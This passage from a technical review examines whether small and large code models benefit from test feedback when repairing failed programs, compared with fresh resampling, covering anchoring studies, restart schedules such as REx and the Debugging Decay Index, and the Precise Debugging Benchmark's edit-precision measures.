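| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | −13.8 | +2.4 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, full precision | 56.1% | −7.9 | +1.6 | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | −6.1 | 0.0 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | −6.9 | +2.6 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | −4.5 | +1.6 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | −1.9 | +0.8 | 6 |

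Neither explanation survives. The penalty for showing the failed program is no smaller at full precision, and it appears in both model families.

Verma concludes that the content of the feedback added nothing measurable, which is correct for each model individually. But the six differences between feedback and placebo are all zero or positive and average 1.5 points. They are not six independent results, because they all come from the same 378 tasks and two come from the same model. Even so, they look more like a small benefit that the experiment was too small to detect than like no benefit.

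Verma also reports that the penalty closely follows the quality of the first attempt, with a correlation of 0.96, and explains that a better model's failed program is a better one to have to work from. Part of that correlation arises because a model that fails 80% of the tasks has many more on which the two conditions can differ than a model that fails 29%. Per failed task, the penalty was about the same for the four weakest models in the table and smaller only for the two largest. The penalty probably shrinks as models improve, but six data points from two model families are too few to show how fast.

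### Measuring the pull of the failed program

The proposed cause is anchoring, meaning that the model stays close to the failed program because that program is in the prompt. Verma measured this by comparing the text of each attempt with the one before it, using a similarity ratio that is 1 for identical programs. With the failed program in the prompt, average similarity was 0.30 to 0.38 higher than under blind resampling. Between 33% and 68% of these retries were near copies (above 0.95), compared with 2% to 14% of blind ones.

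This is good evidence that the models stayed close to the old program, but it doesn't show that staying close was a mistake. A common similarity ratio doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two programs. By that formula, attempt A from the first section, the correct repair of `sum_to`, scores 0.98 against the failed program and counts as a near copy. Attempt C, which renames the variables and keeps the bug, scores lower. A model that diagnosed every fault correctly and changed one line each time would look severely anchored. We also need the pass rates to know that most of the small edits were bad.

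Lower similarity went with a higher pass rate only loosely. Reflection lowered similarity by 0.04 to 0.12 relative to ordinary feedback and cut the share of near copies by about a third. At 3B and 7B, it also had the highest pass rate of the three conditions that showed the failed program. At 1.5B, however, similarity fell by 0.11 and the pass rate did not change. Feedback and placebo differed in similarity by at most 0.04, so the facts in the test output had almost no effect on it.

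A long prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. Verma tested this by adding two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant change, with any effect likely to be under 3.5 points in either direction. This makes distraction a less likely explanation. But the test apparently compared single attempts, since its scores without examples are identical to the first-attempt scores, so its result is not directly comparable with a penalty measured after eight retries.

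### Cases that eight samples had not solved

İşcan's June 2026 study used even smaller models (Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B) and harder cases. Each case paired one model with one task from HumanEval+ or MBPP+, and it qualified only if none of eight stored samples from that model had passed the public tests. The main sample had 290 cases covering 202 tasks. The model made four new attempts under each condition, and a case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the public tests and a hidden set.

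İşcan divided the feedback into more parts than Verma did. Some conditions told the model that its solution had failed and to write a corrected, different one. Some listed up to six failed public tests with their inputs and outputs. The placebo condition replaced these test details with the same number of generic bullet points about requirements.

| Added to the task description | Solved, out of 290 | Average prompt length in characters |
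|---|---|---|
| nothing (blind resampling) | 26 | 406 |
| instruction only | 23 | 478 |
| failed tests only | 15 | 655 |
| failed program and instruction | 8 | 1,290 |
| failed program, instruction and placebo bullets | 11 | 1,476 |
| failed program, instruction and failed tests | 26 | 1,483 |

The condition with the failed program and no facts, which corresponds to Verma's placebo, performed worst. The instruction alone can't explain this result, since adding it to a blind prompt lost İşcan only three cases (18 against 15 disagreements, p = 0.36). The prompt's extra length might explain some of it, but İşcan did not test a prompt padded to the same length with irrelevant code.

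Adding the failed tests brought the total from 8 back up to 26, and the disagreements split 21 to 3. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the model saw different programs in the two conditions after the first round. With the failed program alone, each round built on the model's own earlier retries, while the programs shown with the failed tests came from a separate run in which the model received only test results. Because the model never saw any code in that run, its programs were less likely to be copies of earlier attempts.

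The comparison with the placebo bullets avoids this problem, since both conditions showed the same program and differed only in the bullets. The facts did better, 22 to 7 (corrected p = 0.004). İşcan estimates the advantage at 5.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 8.8, after allowing for tasks that appear with more than one model. This is the best evidence in either study that the content of the message matters. The placebo bullets matched the facts in number and layout, but not in exact length or wording.

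The table also helps check whether test results merely clarify the task. The models solved 15 cases when given only the failed tests and 26 when also given the program, so they seem to have used the two in combination. However, İşcan reports no significance test for that comparison, and the prompt with the program also included the extra instruction.

Even with both, the models did no better than blind resampling. Each condition solved 26 cases, but they had only 6 of those cases in common. If only the public tests had counted, blind resampling would have led 42 to 35, but more of its passing programs failed the hidden tests.

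### How firm is the advantage of facts over a placebo?

İşcan had noticed the two 18-case leads (blind resampling over the failed program alone, and program plus facts over the failed program alone) in an earlier run, and repeated the experiment with new samples to confirm them. Both leads were again 18 cases. But the repeat used the same 290 cases, so it guards against lucky samples but not against unusual tasks. On 60 new cases, the leads shrank to one case each (2 to 1 and 3 to 2), and the placebo bullets beat the facts by 3 to 1. These disagreements are too few to overturn the main result, but they don't support it either.

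A later test cast more doubt on the value of the failure message. Looking back over the main run, İşcan found that program plus facts had beaten blind resampling by 10 cases out of 109 where the best stored program already passed at least a third of the public tests, but had trailed it by 8 out of 159 where the best program passed none. İşcan then made new attempts at 69 cases of the first kind. Program plus facts led blind resampling by 6 cases (p = 0.07) but led the placebo bullets by only 1 (p = 0.50). A richer message, which compared the program's actual and expected behaviour test by test, also beat its placebo by only one case.

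These totals imply that the placebo bullets beat blind resampling by 5 cases. So showing the model its failed program no longer seemed to hurt when that program was already partly right, whatever text came with it. That fits Verma's view that how much anchoring hurts depends on what the model is anchored to. However, this pattern was found after the fact in a small sample, and İşcan did not preregister the follow-up.

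Both studies found that feedback did not beat blind resampling in models of this size, and that showing a failed program without facts usually made results worse. Only one found a significant advantage for facts over a placebo, which Verma notes as a conflict, but both may have measured the same effect. In Verma's six configurations, real feedback recovered between 0% and 7% more of the failed tasks than the placebo did. İşcan's 18-case lead over the failed program alone is 6% of 290 cases, which is within that range.

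If the difference is real, the choice of tasks could explain it. Verma's retries began after a single failure, so another draw could easily have solved many of those tasks, and the facts about the failure were less useful. In İşcan's cases, eight draws had already failed. İşcan's models also saw as many as six failed tests, and the way the programs were passed between runs may have kept the models from getting stuck on one draft.

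Both studies used short, self-contained Python functions and one wording for each kind of prompt. Changing the placebo sentence or the layout of the failed tests could shift the results by a few points, which is as large as the effects in dispute.

### Larger and newer models

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared blind resampling, a placebo and real test output in a code model larger than 7 billion parameters. Several studies of larger models include only some of these conditions.

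In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing a wrong solution affects 11 reasoning models, mostly on mathematics and puzzles. They took the wrong drafts from the strongest open models on each task and told each tested model to check the draft before answering. On the one task that involved code, finding an input that makes a short function return a given output, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 75.8% to 54.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 89.2% to 81.0%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tested only on mathematics, lost much less. Across four small sets of competition problems, GPT-5's change ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 6, and Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than 4.

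On most tasks, telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their scores. That prompt is close to a placebo condition because it gives a failed solution and a verdict without details. So anchoring affects larger models as well as tiny ones, though it seems weak in the strongest ones tested. Cheng and colleagues did not ask any model to repair a program.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a placebo test of whether the content of feedback matters. The study gave 13 open models up to ten attempts at each of 512 Codeforces programming problems. In one condition, the model saw its previous attempt and a bare request to revise it. In another, a second copy of the same model saw the test results and wrote feedback for the first. The models solved an average of 52.8% of the problems with the bare request and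 57.0% with the feedback. Ten models did better with feedback, including GPT-OSS-120B (77.5% to 82.4%) and Qwen3.5-27B (71.9% to 81.4%). The three that did worse were the Llama models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters and were also among the weakest programmers.

This suggests that stronger models do benefit from the content. But writing the feedback also let the model reason more, so a fair placebo would have to include as much reasoning without the test results. The conditions also started from different first attempts, whose scores differed by about 7 points for Qwen3.5-27B. Because Cupiał and colleagues ran no blind resampling, we can't tell from the figures whether either kind of retry was better than starting again.

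Adnan and Kuhn compared feedback with fresh attempts in Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. When a model failed to solve a task in six calls with ordinary error messages, they retried the task in two ways, with six fresh attempts and with a new loop whose feedback showed the program with each variable's value written beside the line that set it.

On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that call many software libraries, the new loop solved 299 of 1,014 cases and fresh attempts solved 227. (The paper's abstract gives the loop's rate as 26.7% instead of 29.5%.) The loop began with a fresh attempt, which solved about 96 cases before any feedback. Excluding cases solved on the first attempt from both totals, the loop's lead is about 200 to 130. The lead also grew with model size, from 93 versus 84 at 7B to 58 versus 34 at 72B.

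The extra detail also made the models less likely to repeat the failed program. On BigCodeBench, 28% of retries were identical to the failed program with ordinary error messages, compared with 8% when the variable values were included. Verma's small models did not respond this way to the facts.

These results are the strongest sign so far that the balance changes with model size, but they come from single runs, and on BigCodeBench the same tests supplied the feedback and judged the programs. On LiveCodeBench, which has hidden tests and more algorithmic problems, the loop solved 22 of 449 cases and fresh attempts solved 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that programs there fail because the model chose the wrong algorithm, in which case the variable values would just show the wrong plan being carried out, but they did not sort the failures by cause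 to check this. Without a placebo, we also can't tell how much of the gain on BigCodeBench came from the values themselves, because a larger model might benefit just from seeing its program again with any new annotation.

In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) found that feedback clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 15 hard coding tasks. A loop that ran the code and passed the results back to the model solved all 15, while independent sampling with the same number of tokens levelled off at 13, even though the tests were used to pick the best sample. They attribute the gap to the outside information that running the code provides. When they changed only the kind of feedback, test results led to working programs far more efficiently than the model's own criticism did, and a linter, which checks code without running it, did not help. The set of tasks is small, though, and the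 loop's lead over independent sampling was only two tasks.

Another way to check is to stop a coding agent from running code at all. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fixed 63% of the bugs it was given when it could not run code and 64% when it could, and it used 56% fewer tokens without execution. An open agent using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fixed 10% either way. This is not a placebo test, because an agent that can't run code gets no execution feedback, real or fake. The results also don't show that facts about the failure are useless to these agents, since each task in SWE-bench Verified starts with a bug report, which often describes what went wrong.

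## When is a fresh start better than another round of repair?

After each failure, the user can either ask the model to repair the latest program again or discard it and sample a new one from the original prompt. The better choice depends on how the chance of a successful repair changes from round to round.

### What happens over successive rounds

The chance that another round of repair will fix the code usually falls quickly. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) ran the repair loops of several existing tools with three different models, on code generation, test writing and code translation. Returns diminished over successive rounds, and the tools differed mainly in how soon this happened.

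*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) tracked GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten repair attempts on HumanEval, MBPP+ and the introductory and competition levels of APPS, in Python and Java. The first retry produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. After that retry, runs that eventually recovered were 46 percentage points ahead of runs that never did. Part of that gap follows from the definition of recovery, because a run that recovers on its first retry already passes every test.

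Recovery depended mostly on the task. The models wrote several first programs for each task, and a failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first program for the same task had passed as it was if all of them had failed.

Blind resampling could produce a difference of that size. Suppose a model writes five first programs per task, and each program has a 50% chance of passing on half the tasks and no chance on the others. On a solvable task, all five fail one time in 32. So only one in 33 of the tasks where all five failed is solvable, while all the tasks with at least one success are. If the model then just tries again, it replaces a failed program with a passing one 33 times as often on the tasks with a success, however many retries it gets.

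This doesn't prove that the three models were resampling, because diagnosis would also work best on tasks that a model can already solve. Correcting a fault requires knowing what the correct code would do. A comparison with fresh attempts would be most informative on the tasks where every first program failed, since fresh attempts seldom succeed there and a high recovery rate would be hard to explain by luck.

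Two comparisons at equal budgets found no benefit from long repair loops. *Studying and Understanding the Effectiveness and Failures of Conversational LLM-Based Repair* (2025) tested ChatRepair, a tool that revises a patch over a conversation with ChatGPT. With 24 calls per bug, it had no significant advantage over independent prompts. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) retried 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several models share a task. Adding self-reflection or a critic gave no advantage over running the system again without guidance.

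### How a loop gets stuck

In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, about 38% of the unrecovered runs produced the same wrong program for ten attempts when the prompt contained only a critique, and about 49% did so when it contained the full history of earlier refinements. These runs were not even resampling, because ten identical programs amount to a single draw. The near copies in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* are a milder case of the same problem.

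*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) treats the repair loop as a dynamical system, C(t+1) = F(C(t)), in which each program depends only on the one before it. This holds if the prompt contains no history. A program that the model returns unchanged is a fixed point. Under greedy decoding the loop can never leave it, and under sampling it has the same, possibly small, chance of leaving in every round. The editing format can also keep the program from changing. When a model in that study proposed a search-and-replace edit that didn't match the file, the software left the program as it was.

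Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires* directly measures the pull towards a failed action. Apart from the MBPP test described earlier, it tests six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on tool calls, which are short commands such as `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. Gumaan made a correct call wrong, for instance by dropping a required argument, and ran the same before-and-after comparison as in the MBPP test.

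The failure record raised the log-probability of the failed call by 17.4 nats on average. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. Greedy decoding would have repeated it token for token in 19% of cases, up from 0%.

To test whether any recorded failure makes any plausible call more likely, Gumaan showed two of the models a different wrong call with its own real error message. The log-probability of the original wrong call was 13.7 nats lower than when its own failure was in the prompt, so most of the increase came from seeing that particular call. The control probably understates this effect, because the two wrong calls were variants of the same correct call and shared most of their text.

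Rewording the error message made almost no difference, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. A second failure of the same call added another 3.3 nats.

Deleting the failed call from the prompt can make repetition much worse, as Gumaan found with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks in which the model chose its own calls. The share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%. The share of tasks solved fell from 42% to 33%, though that difference could be due to chance. Deleting the call returned the prompt to its earlier state, and because the model used greedy decoding, it made the same call again.

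A fresh start therefore needs either a temperature above zero or a different prompt. *Blueprint2Code*, a 2025 code-writing system, changes the prompt. After five failed rounds of debugging, it discards the program and starts again from its next-best plan.

### Should the model remember the failure?

Yang argues that clearing the prompt before a retry always helps. In his model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and each later attempt succeeds with a lower probability p₁ because the failure is still in the prompt. The chance of success within K attempts is then

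p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)].

Fitting this to an agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2% in three gives p₁ = 11.3%. Yang calculates that clean restarts would have solved 21% more tasks.

The calculation ignores the conditional baseline, because it assumes that a clean retry succeeds 76.1% of the time even on tasks the agent has just failed. Yang's data on another agent, USEagent, show how much this matters. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five fresh ones. The same formula then gives a p₁ of about 7%, well below its 33.2% single-attempt rate, even though no failed attempt was in the prompt. Yang attributes this shortfall to differences in task difficulty.

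Direct comparisons of prompts with and without history have had conflicting results. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, including the full history did not improve the recovery rate overall and lowered it by 7.5 points on competition problems. *LEAF* (2026) found that history helped newer models controlling robots. Over three attempts, GPT-6 Astra went from 45% to 62% when it retried without memory of its failures and to 86% when it kept its history. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 44% to 58% without memory and to 79% with it. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained only 10.8 points from its history.

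Stronger models may make better use of a record of failure. The tasks also differ. When a robot drops an object, the agent learns something about the object that wasn't in its prompt, whereas the description of a programming puzzle usually includes everything needed to solve it. We would need to run the same comparison on code with the 2026 models to know which explanation matters more.

A compromise is to keep a description of the failure and drop the failed code. When Gumaan replaced each failed call with a short note on what had gone wrong, exact repeats fell from 31% to 16%, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance and the model did not solve more tasks.

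*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) had more success with small models that write programs for robots. Its system turned each failure into guidance for the next program. Across 354 failures by the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, this guidance raised the recovery rate within five retries by 18.1 percentage points over blind resampling. However, guidance from a different episode of the same task did almost as well, trailing by 2.3 points (95% interval −1.1 to 5.6). Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from general advice about the task rather than from diagnosing the particular failure. On a stacking task, the 32-billion-parameter version recovered from 52 of 55 failures with or without the guidance.

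### Working out when to restart

In an invented example, a model's first program has failed, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.30. If that repair fails, a second succeeds with probability 0.12, and if that fails too, a third succeeds with probability 0.04. A fresh draw succeeds with probability 0.10. A user who looks only one attempt ahead should repair up to twice, because 0.30 and 0.12 are both above 0.10, and then restart, because 0.04 is below it.

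An earlier restart can be better when the user looks beyond the next attempt, because a fresh draw that fails still leaves a new program for the model to repair. Suppose these repairs have the same chances of success as before, and the user repeats a cycle of one fresh draw followed by a fixed number of repairs, stopping at the first success.

| Repairs after each fresh draw | Chance that a cycle succeeds | Average attempts per cycle | Average attempts per success |
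|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 1.90 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 44.6% | 2.53 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 3.08 | 6.6 |

Here, it is best to repair each draw once before starting fresh. A second repair is more likely to succeed than a fresh draw (12% versus 10%), but it delays the next draw's first repair, which has a 30% chance. If two attempts remain after one failed repair, a fresh draw followed, if needed, by its first repair has a 37% chance of success, compared with 21% for a second repair followed by a fresh draw.

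Restarting after two repairs is still right if a new program would be no easier to repair than the old one has become, which could happen if the model misreads the task the same way every time. The fresh draw's probability of success must be the conditional baseline, not the average over all tasks.

### The Debugging Decay Index

In practice, users don't know these probabilities and have to estimate them. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, do this with a curve for each model. At each attempt t, they divide the number of problems solved by the number still unsolved when the attempt began. They then fit

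E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the success rate of the first attempt and λ is the rate of decay. Their rule restarts the model, with only the original problem in its prompt, once the fitted curve has lost θ percent of its initial value. This happens at

t_θ = ln(100/(100 − θ))/λ,

rounded up to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11, so the curve loses half its value at 0.62 and 80% at 1.44, and the rule restarts after one or two attempts at repair.

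Adnan and Kuhn fitted the curve to 17 models on HumanEval. An eighteenth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved everything too quickly to fit. They tested restarts on nine of the 17 models, with six attempts in total. Restarting at an 80% loss beat continued repair for all nine, by 0.4 to 9.1 points. Restarting at a 50% loss helped seven, and Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, from 72.6% to 82.3%.

These gains show that some fresh draws are better than none, but they don't show that the index finds the right moment to restart. Adnan and Kuhn compared restarts with continued repair but not with six fresh attempts. Blind resampling might have done as well for Llama 3.1 8B, which solved more of HumanEval by resampling than by repair in Arimbur's study. The curves also came from the same benchmark as the test.

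A deeper problem is that the rule compares repair with the model's first attempt instead of with a fresh draw on the same failed tasks. The success rate of blind resampling also decays. In the earlier example with p = 0.6 and p = 0, successive draws solve 30%, 17%, 8% and 4% of the remaining tasks. A curve fitted to those rates has a λ of about 0.6, not far below the study's median of 0.76, even though the model has done no debugging.

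A single schedule also doesn't account for differences between tasks. In Arimbur's study, Llama 3.1 8B solved one HumanEval problem on its fourth attempt but failed another on all five. It would be better to decide separately for each program whether to repair it or start over.

### REx and the bandit problem

Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024), treat the choice between repairing and starting over as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payout rates must decide whether to keep playing the best one so far or try another. In their algorithm, REx, each program is a machine, and repairing it is a play, which wins if the new program passes every test. One of the machines is an empty program, and "repairing" it means writing a new program from scratch.

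For each program, REx keeps a probability distribution over the chance that a repair will succeed. If the program passes a fraction h of the tests and N repairs of it have failed, the distribution is

Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h) + N),

where the constant C sets how much the test score counts. The empty program has no test score, so its distribution is Beta(1, 1 + N). REx draws one random number from each distribution and repairs the program with the highest, a method called Thompson sampling.

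```python
def rex(task, C=20):
    programs, fails = [EMPTY], {EMPTY: 0}

    def draw(p):
        if p is EMPTY:
            return beta(1, 1 + fails[p])
        h = share_of_tests_passed(p)
        return beta(1 + C*h, 1 + C*(1 - h) + fails[p])

    while True:
        chosen = max(programs, key=draw)
        new = repair(task, chosen)    # EMPTY gives a fresh program
        if share_of_tests_passed(new) == 1:
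            return new
        fails[chosen] += 1
        programs.append(new)
        fails[new] = 0
```

The distribution for a non-empty program has mean (1 + Ch)/(2 + C + N). (The paper's denominator has 2C instead of C, which doesn't match its own distribution.) With C = 20, the means are as follows.

| Program | Failed repairs | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes 80% of the tests | 0 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 |
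| passes 80% of the tests | 10 | Beta(17, 15) | 0.53 |
| passes no tests | 0 | Beta(1, 21) | 0.05 |
| empty | 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| empty | 10 | Beta(1, 11) | 0.08 |

These means are useful for ranking programs but are not realistic success rates. A program that passes no tests ranks below a fresh start until 20 fresh starts have failed, while a program that passes most of them gets many repairs. This fits the follow-up in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, where seeing its failed program no longer seemed to hurt a model if that program was already partly right. REx also keeps every program, so a fresh start never discards a good one.

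Tang and colleagues tested REx with GPT-4 on APPS, on visual puzzles from the ARC collection, and on 38 problems that ask for a loop invariant, a logical condition that stays true each time a loop runs. They compared it with simpler schedules, such as always repairing the best program or repairing a fixed set of first programs in turn. REx needed about half as many model calls on competition-level APPS problems and between a half and a fifth as many on loop invariants, but it saved no calls on introductory APPS problems. With up to 300 calls per problem, it usually solved only slightly more problems than the other schedules. Tang and colleagues expect progress on the hardest problems to come from better models.

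REx is only as good as its test score. Program D from the first section, which stores the tested answer, would outrank the original `sum_to` despite having the same fault. The score also doesn't measure whether the last edit was sensible. CodeTriage, the system in *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026), learns from earlier repair trees which proposed edits to pursue, based on the content of each edit and the state of the program it would change.

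## Do the model's edits land on the fault?

A model that has found a fault can usually correct it by changing a few lines, while a model that writes a fresh solution tends to change many. If we know where the fault is, we can compare the model's edits with the faulty lines. In an ordinary failed program, someone has to find the fault first, so it is easier to break a correct program in a known place.

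*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) did this with thousands of programs. The benchmark was released in April 2026, and a later revision added harder bugs and newer models. Its two main measures are edit precision, the share of a model's edited lines that were necessary to fix the bugs, and bug recall, the share of the known bugs that the model fixed.

### Breaking a program in known places

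The correct programs come from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. For each single-line bug, software randomly chooses whether to add, delete or change a line, what type of bug to create (such as a wrong boundary or a misused library function) and which lines are eligible. GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes the bug. The software runs the tests and keeps the bug only if the program fails them. After 20 tries on each correct program, the software combines up to four of the bugs it kept in one copy of the program, at least three lines apart.

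To create a multi-line bug, the model changes a block of neighbouring lines (two to four in the original set). The software then checks that the bug is atomic, meaning that its smallest fix is a single unbroken run of lines. One-line bugs meet this condition automatically. For a longer block, the software tries every partial fix, restoring some but not all of the changed lines, and discards the bug if any of these fixes passes the tests. A four-line block has 14 partial fixes.

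The single-line set began with 7,591 broken programs. Zhu and colleagues ran nine models on them and removed the 1,840 programs that at least seven models had repaired with no unnecessary edits. This made the remaining 5,751 more useful for comparing models, but lowered every model's score without changing their ranking. GPT-5.1-Codex's precision, for example, was 50% on the full set and 40% on the filtered one.

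### How the scores work

Suppose that a program has k bugs, that the reference fix for bug i changes |Eᵢ| lines, and that the model changes |Ê| lines in total. The software matches the model's edits to the bugs by position and content. To check bug i, it builds a program with the model's edits for that bug and the reference fixes for all the others, and runs the tests. Let Fᵢ be 1 if this program passes and 0 if it fails. Then

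edit precision = (F₁|E₁| + … + Fₖ|Eₖ|) / |Ê|

bug recall = (F₁ + … + Fₖ) / k.

If a program has two one-line bugs and the model edits ten lines and fixes both, recall is 2/2 = 1 and precision is 2/10 = 0.2. If the model edits only the two faulty lines but gets one of them wrong, both scores are 0.5. Precision therefore depends on whether an edit works as well as on where it falls, so a model gets no credit for finding a faulty line if it changes that line incorrectly.

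The bugs have to be atomic for the formulas to work. If the reference fix changed three lines but one of them was enough, a model that changed only that line would get credit for three lines after editing one, and its precision would be 3.

The bugs must also be independent, so that fixing one doesn't change how the others must be fixed. Suppose `sum_to` has two bugs: the loop stops at n − 1, and the total starts at 1 instead of 0. A model could correct both by changing the last line to `return total + n - 1`. But to check the loop bug, the software would first restore the starting value of 0, and `sum_to(4)` would then return 9 instead of 10. The check for the starting value would fail in a similar way, so a correct program would have a recall of 0. Keeping the bugs a few lines apart makes these interactions less common. In a manual review, Zhu and colleagues found such interactions in about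 1.65% of cases.

Some good fixes are slightly longer than the reference. In the original faulty `sum_to`, a model could change the loop to `range(n)` and the next line to `total += i + 1`. Neither change works without the other, but this repair has a precision of only 1/2 under the formula above, because the reference fix changes one line. The benchmark therefore has a tolerance, ε, the number of extra lines per bug that can still count as necessary. The software looks for the shortest run of the model's edited lines that fixes the bug and credits that many lines, up to the length of the reference fix plus ε. With ε = 2, the setting for single-line bugs, the two-line repair has a precision of 1. Unnecessary lines still lower the precision.

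### High pass rates with low precision

The prompt told the models to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits and not write a new solution. The scores below are for six of the nine models on the filtered single-line set.

| Model | Edit precision | Bug recall | Programs passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
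| Kimi K2 Thinking | 51.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests about equally often, but Claude's precision was nearly twice as high. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the highest pass rate of all nine models and the second-lowest precision. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed less often (71.4%) but was slightly more precise (48.4%), and Kimi K2 showed the same pattern.

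A model's precision could be low only because it fixed fewer bugs. To correct roughly for this, we can divide each model's precision by its recall, which estimates what its precision would be if it had fixed every bug with the same amount of editing. The result is about 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5.1-Codex, so most of the gap in precision comes from extra edits.

Zhu and colleagues wanted new bugs for the revised benchmark because the newest models might have seen the earlier set in training, so they had Claude Opus 4.7 write multi-line bugs on the scale of whole code repositories. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a precision of about 78%. Opus 4.7 may have had an advantage on bugs that it wrote itself, but Gemini matched its precision without one. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84.3% of the programs with a precision of 60.9%, while GPT-5.1-Codex passed on 68.6% with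 a precision of 37.1%.

### Asking for small edits

These scores depend heavily on the instruction to make minimal edits. When Zhu and colleagues removed that instruction in a test on 500 single-line programs from BigCodeBench, precision and recall fell for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision dropped by 40 percentage points, GPT-5.1-Codex's was below 20%, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5's was under 60%.

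Zhu and colleagues infer that Gemini's precision comes mostly from following instructions and not from an awareness of what needs editing. But the instruction doesn't identify the faulty lines, so to follow it and still pass the tests, Gemini had to change the right lines and leave the others alone. The model rewrites much more of the same programs without the instruction, but this doesn't show that it couldn't find the faults. Its large edits may reflect a preference for thorough revision.

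GPT-5.1-Codex's results are harder to interpret because it made many unnecessary edits even when told not to. Precision alone can't show whether it was unable to isolate the faults or found them and improved the surrounding code anyway.

### More attempts, but not more precise ones

If models used feedback to narrow down the fault, we might expect their edits to become more precise with each attempt. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 500 programs from the BigCodeBench part of the single-line set. In one condition, a model that failed saw its failed attempts and could revise its program up to three times. In the other, it also saw the tests and error messages and had up to three attempts.

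Pass rates and recall rose in both conditions, while precision mostly stayed flat or fell. Precision was often lower with test feedback than without it. Claude Code had the highest precision of the systems that received feedback, at only about 50%.

Flat precision is worse than it may seem. Each newly fixed bug raises the numerator of precision, so a model that fixed more bugs with the same number of edited lines would become more precise. Because precision stayed flat, the models must also have edited more lines. We would expect this if they were making broader changes until something worked.

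But the experiment doesn't prove that the models ignored the feedback. It had no placebo, and the retry prompt described the earlier programs as failed attempts that should be avoided, which may have encouraged the models to change more. A model might also have used an error message to find the fault and then added checks around it to make sure the next attempt passed.

### From edits to diagnosis

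A small, correct edit is better evidence of diagnosis than a rewrite, but a model can also make one without diagnosing the fault. Because of anchoring, a model already tends to copy most of the failed program. Copying alone gets no credit under the formula, because the bug remains. But if the model had copied `sum_to` and happened to write the loop correctly, Attempt A from the first section would still score a perfect 1 on both measures, as it would if the model had diagnosed the bug.

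High precision in the main test is also weak evidence about how models use feedback, because they received only the task description and the broken program. They could find the fault by comparing the two, which is a debugging skill but is different from learning from a failure. In the experiment that did include test results, precision did not improve.

Some correct edits also score badly because they differ from the reference fix. If the reference fix for `sum_to` changes the loop, the one-line repair `return total + n` scores 0 on both measures unless the software matches it to that fix.

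This problem shows up in the results table, where DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex have an average recall lower than their pass rate. That should never happen, because a program that passes every test has no known bugs left and should have a recall of 1. Zhu and colleagues report that 16.5% of passing programs had a recall below 1. In their manual review, 70% of these contained working fixes that the software had failed to match, usually because the model had restructured the code. Another 20% used a different minimal fix, and 10% involved interacting bugs. These errors also lower precision, and they hurt models that rewrite the most.

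The manual review covered 240 patches, including some that passed the tests and had full recall but imperfect precision. These patches contained several kinds of extra edits.

| Kind of edit | Share |
|---|---|
| Changes to code that was already correct | 66.8% |
| A correct fix that was longer than necessary | 13.7% |
| Redundant checks, such as a test for missing input | 9.8% |
| A complete rewrite | 7.8% |
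| A fix for a real bug that the reference solution also had | 1.9% |

Most of the imprecise patches contained the necessary fix along with changes to the code around it, which is compatible with a correct diagnosis. Only about one in 13 were complete rewrites, for which resampling is the most natural explanation.

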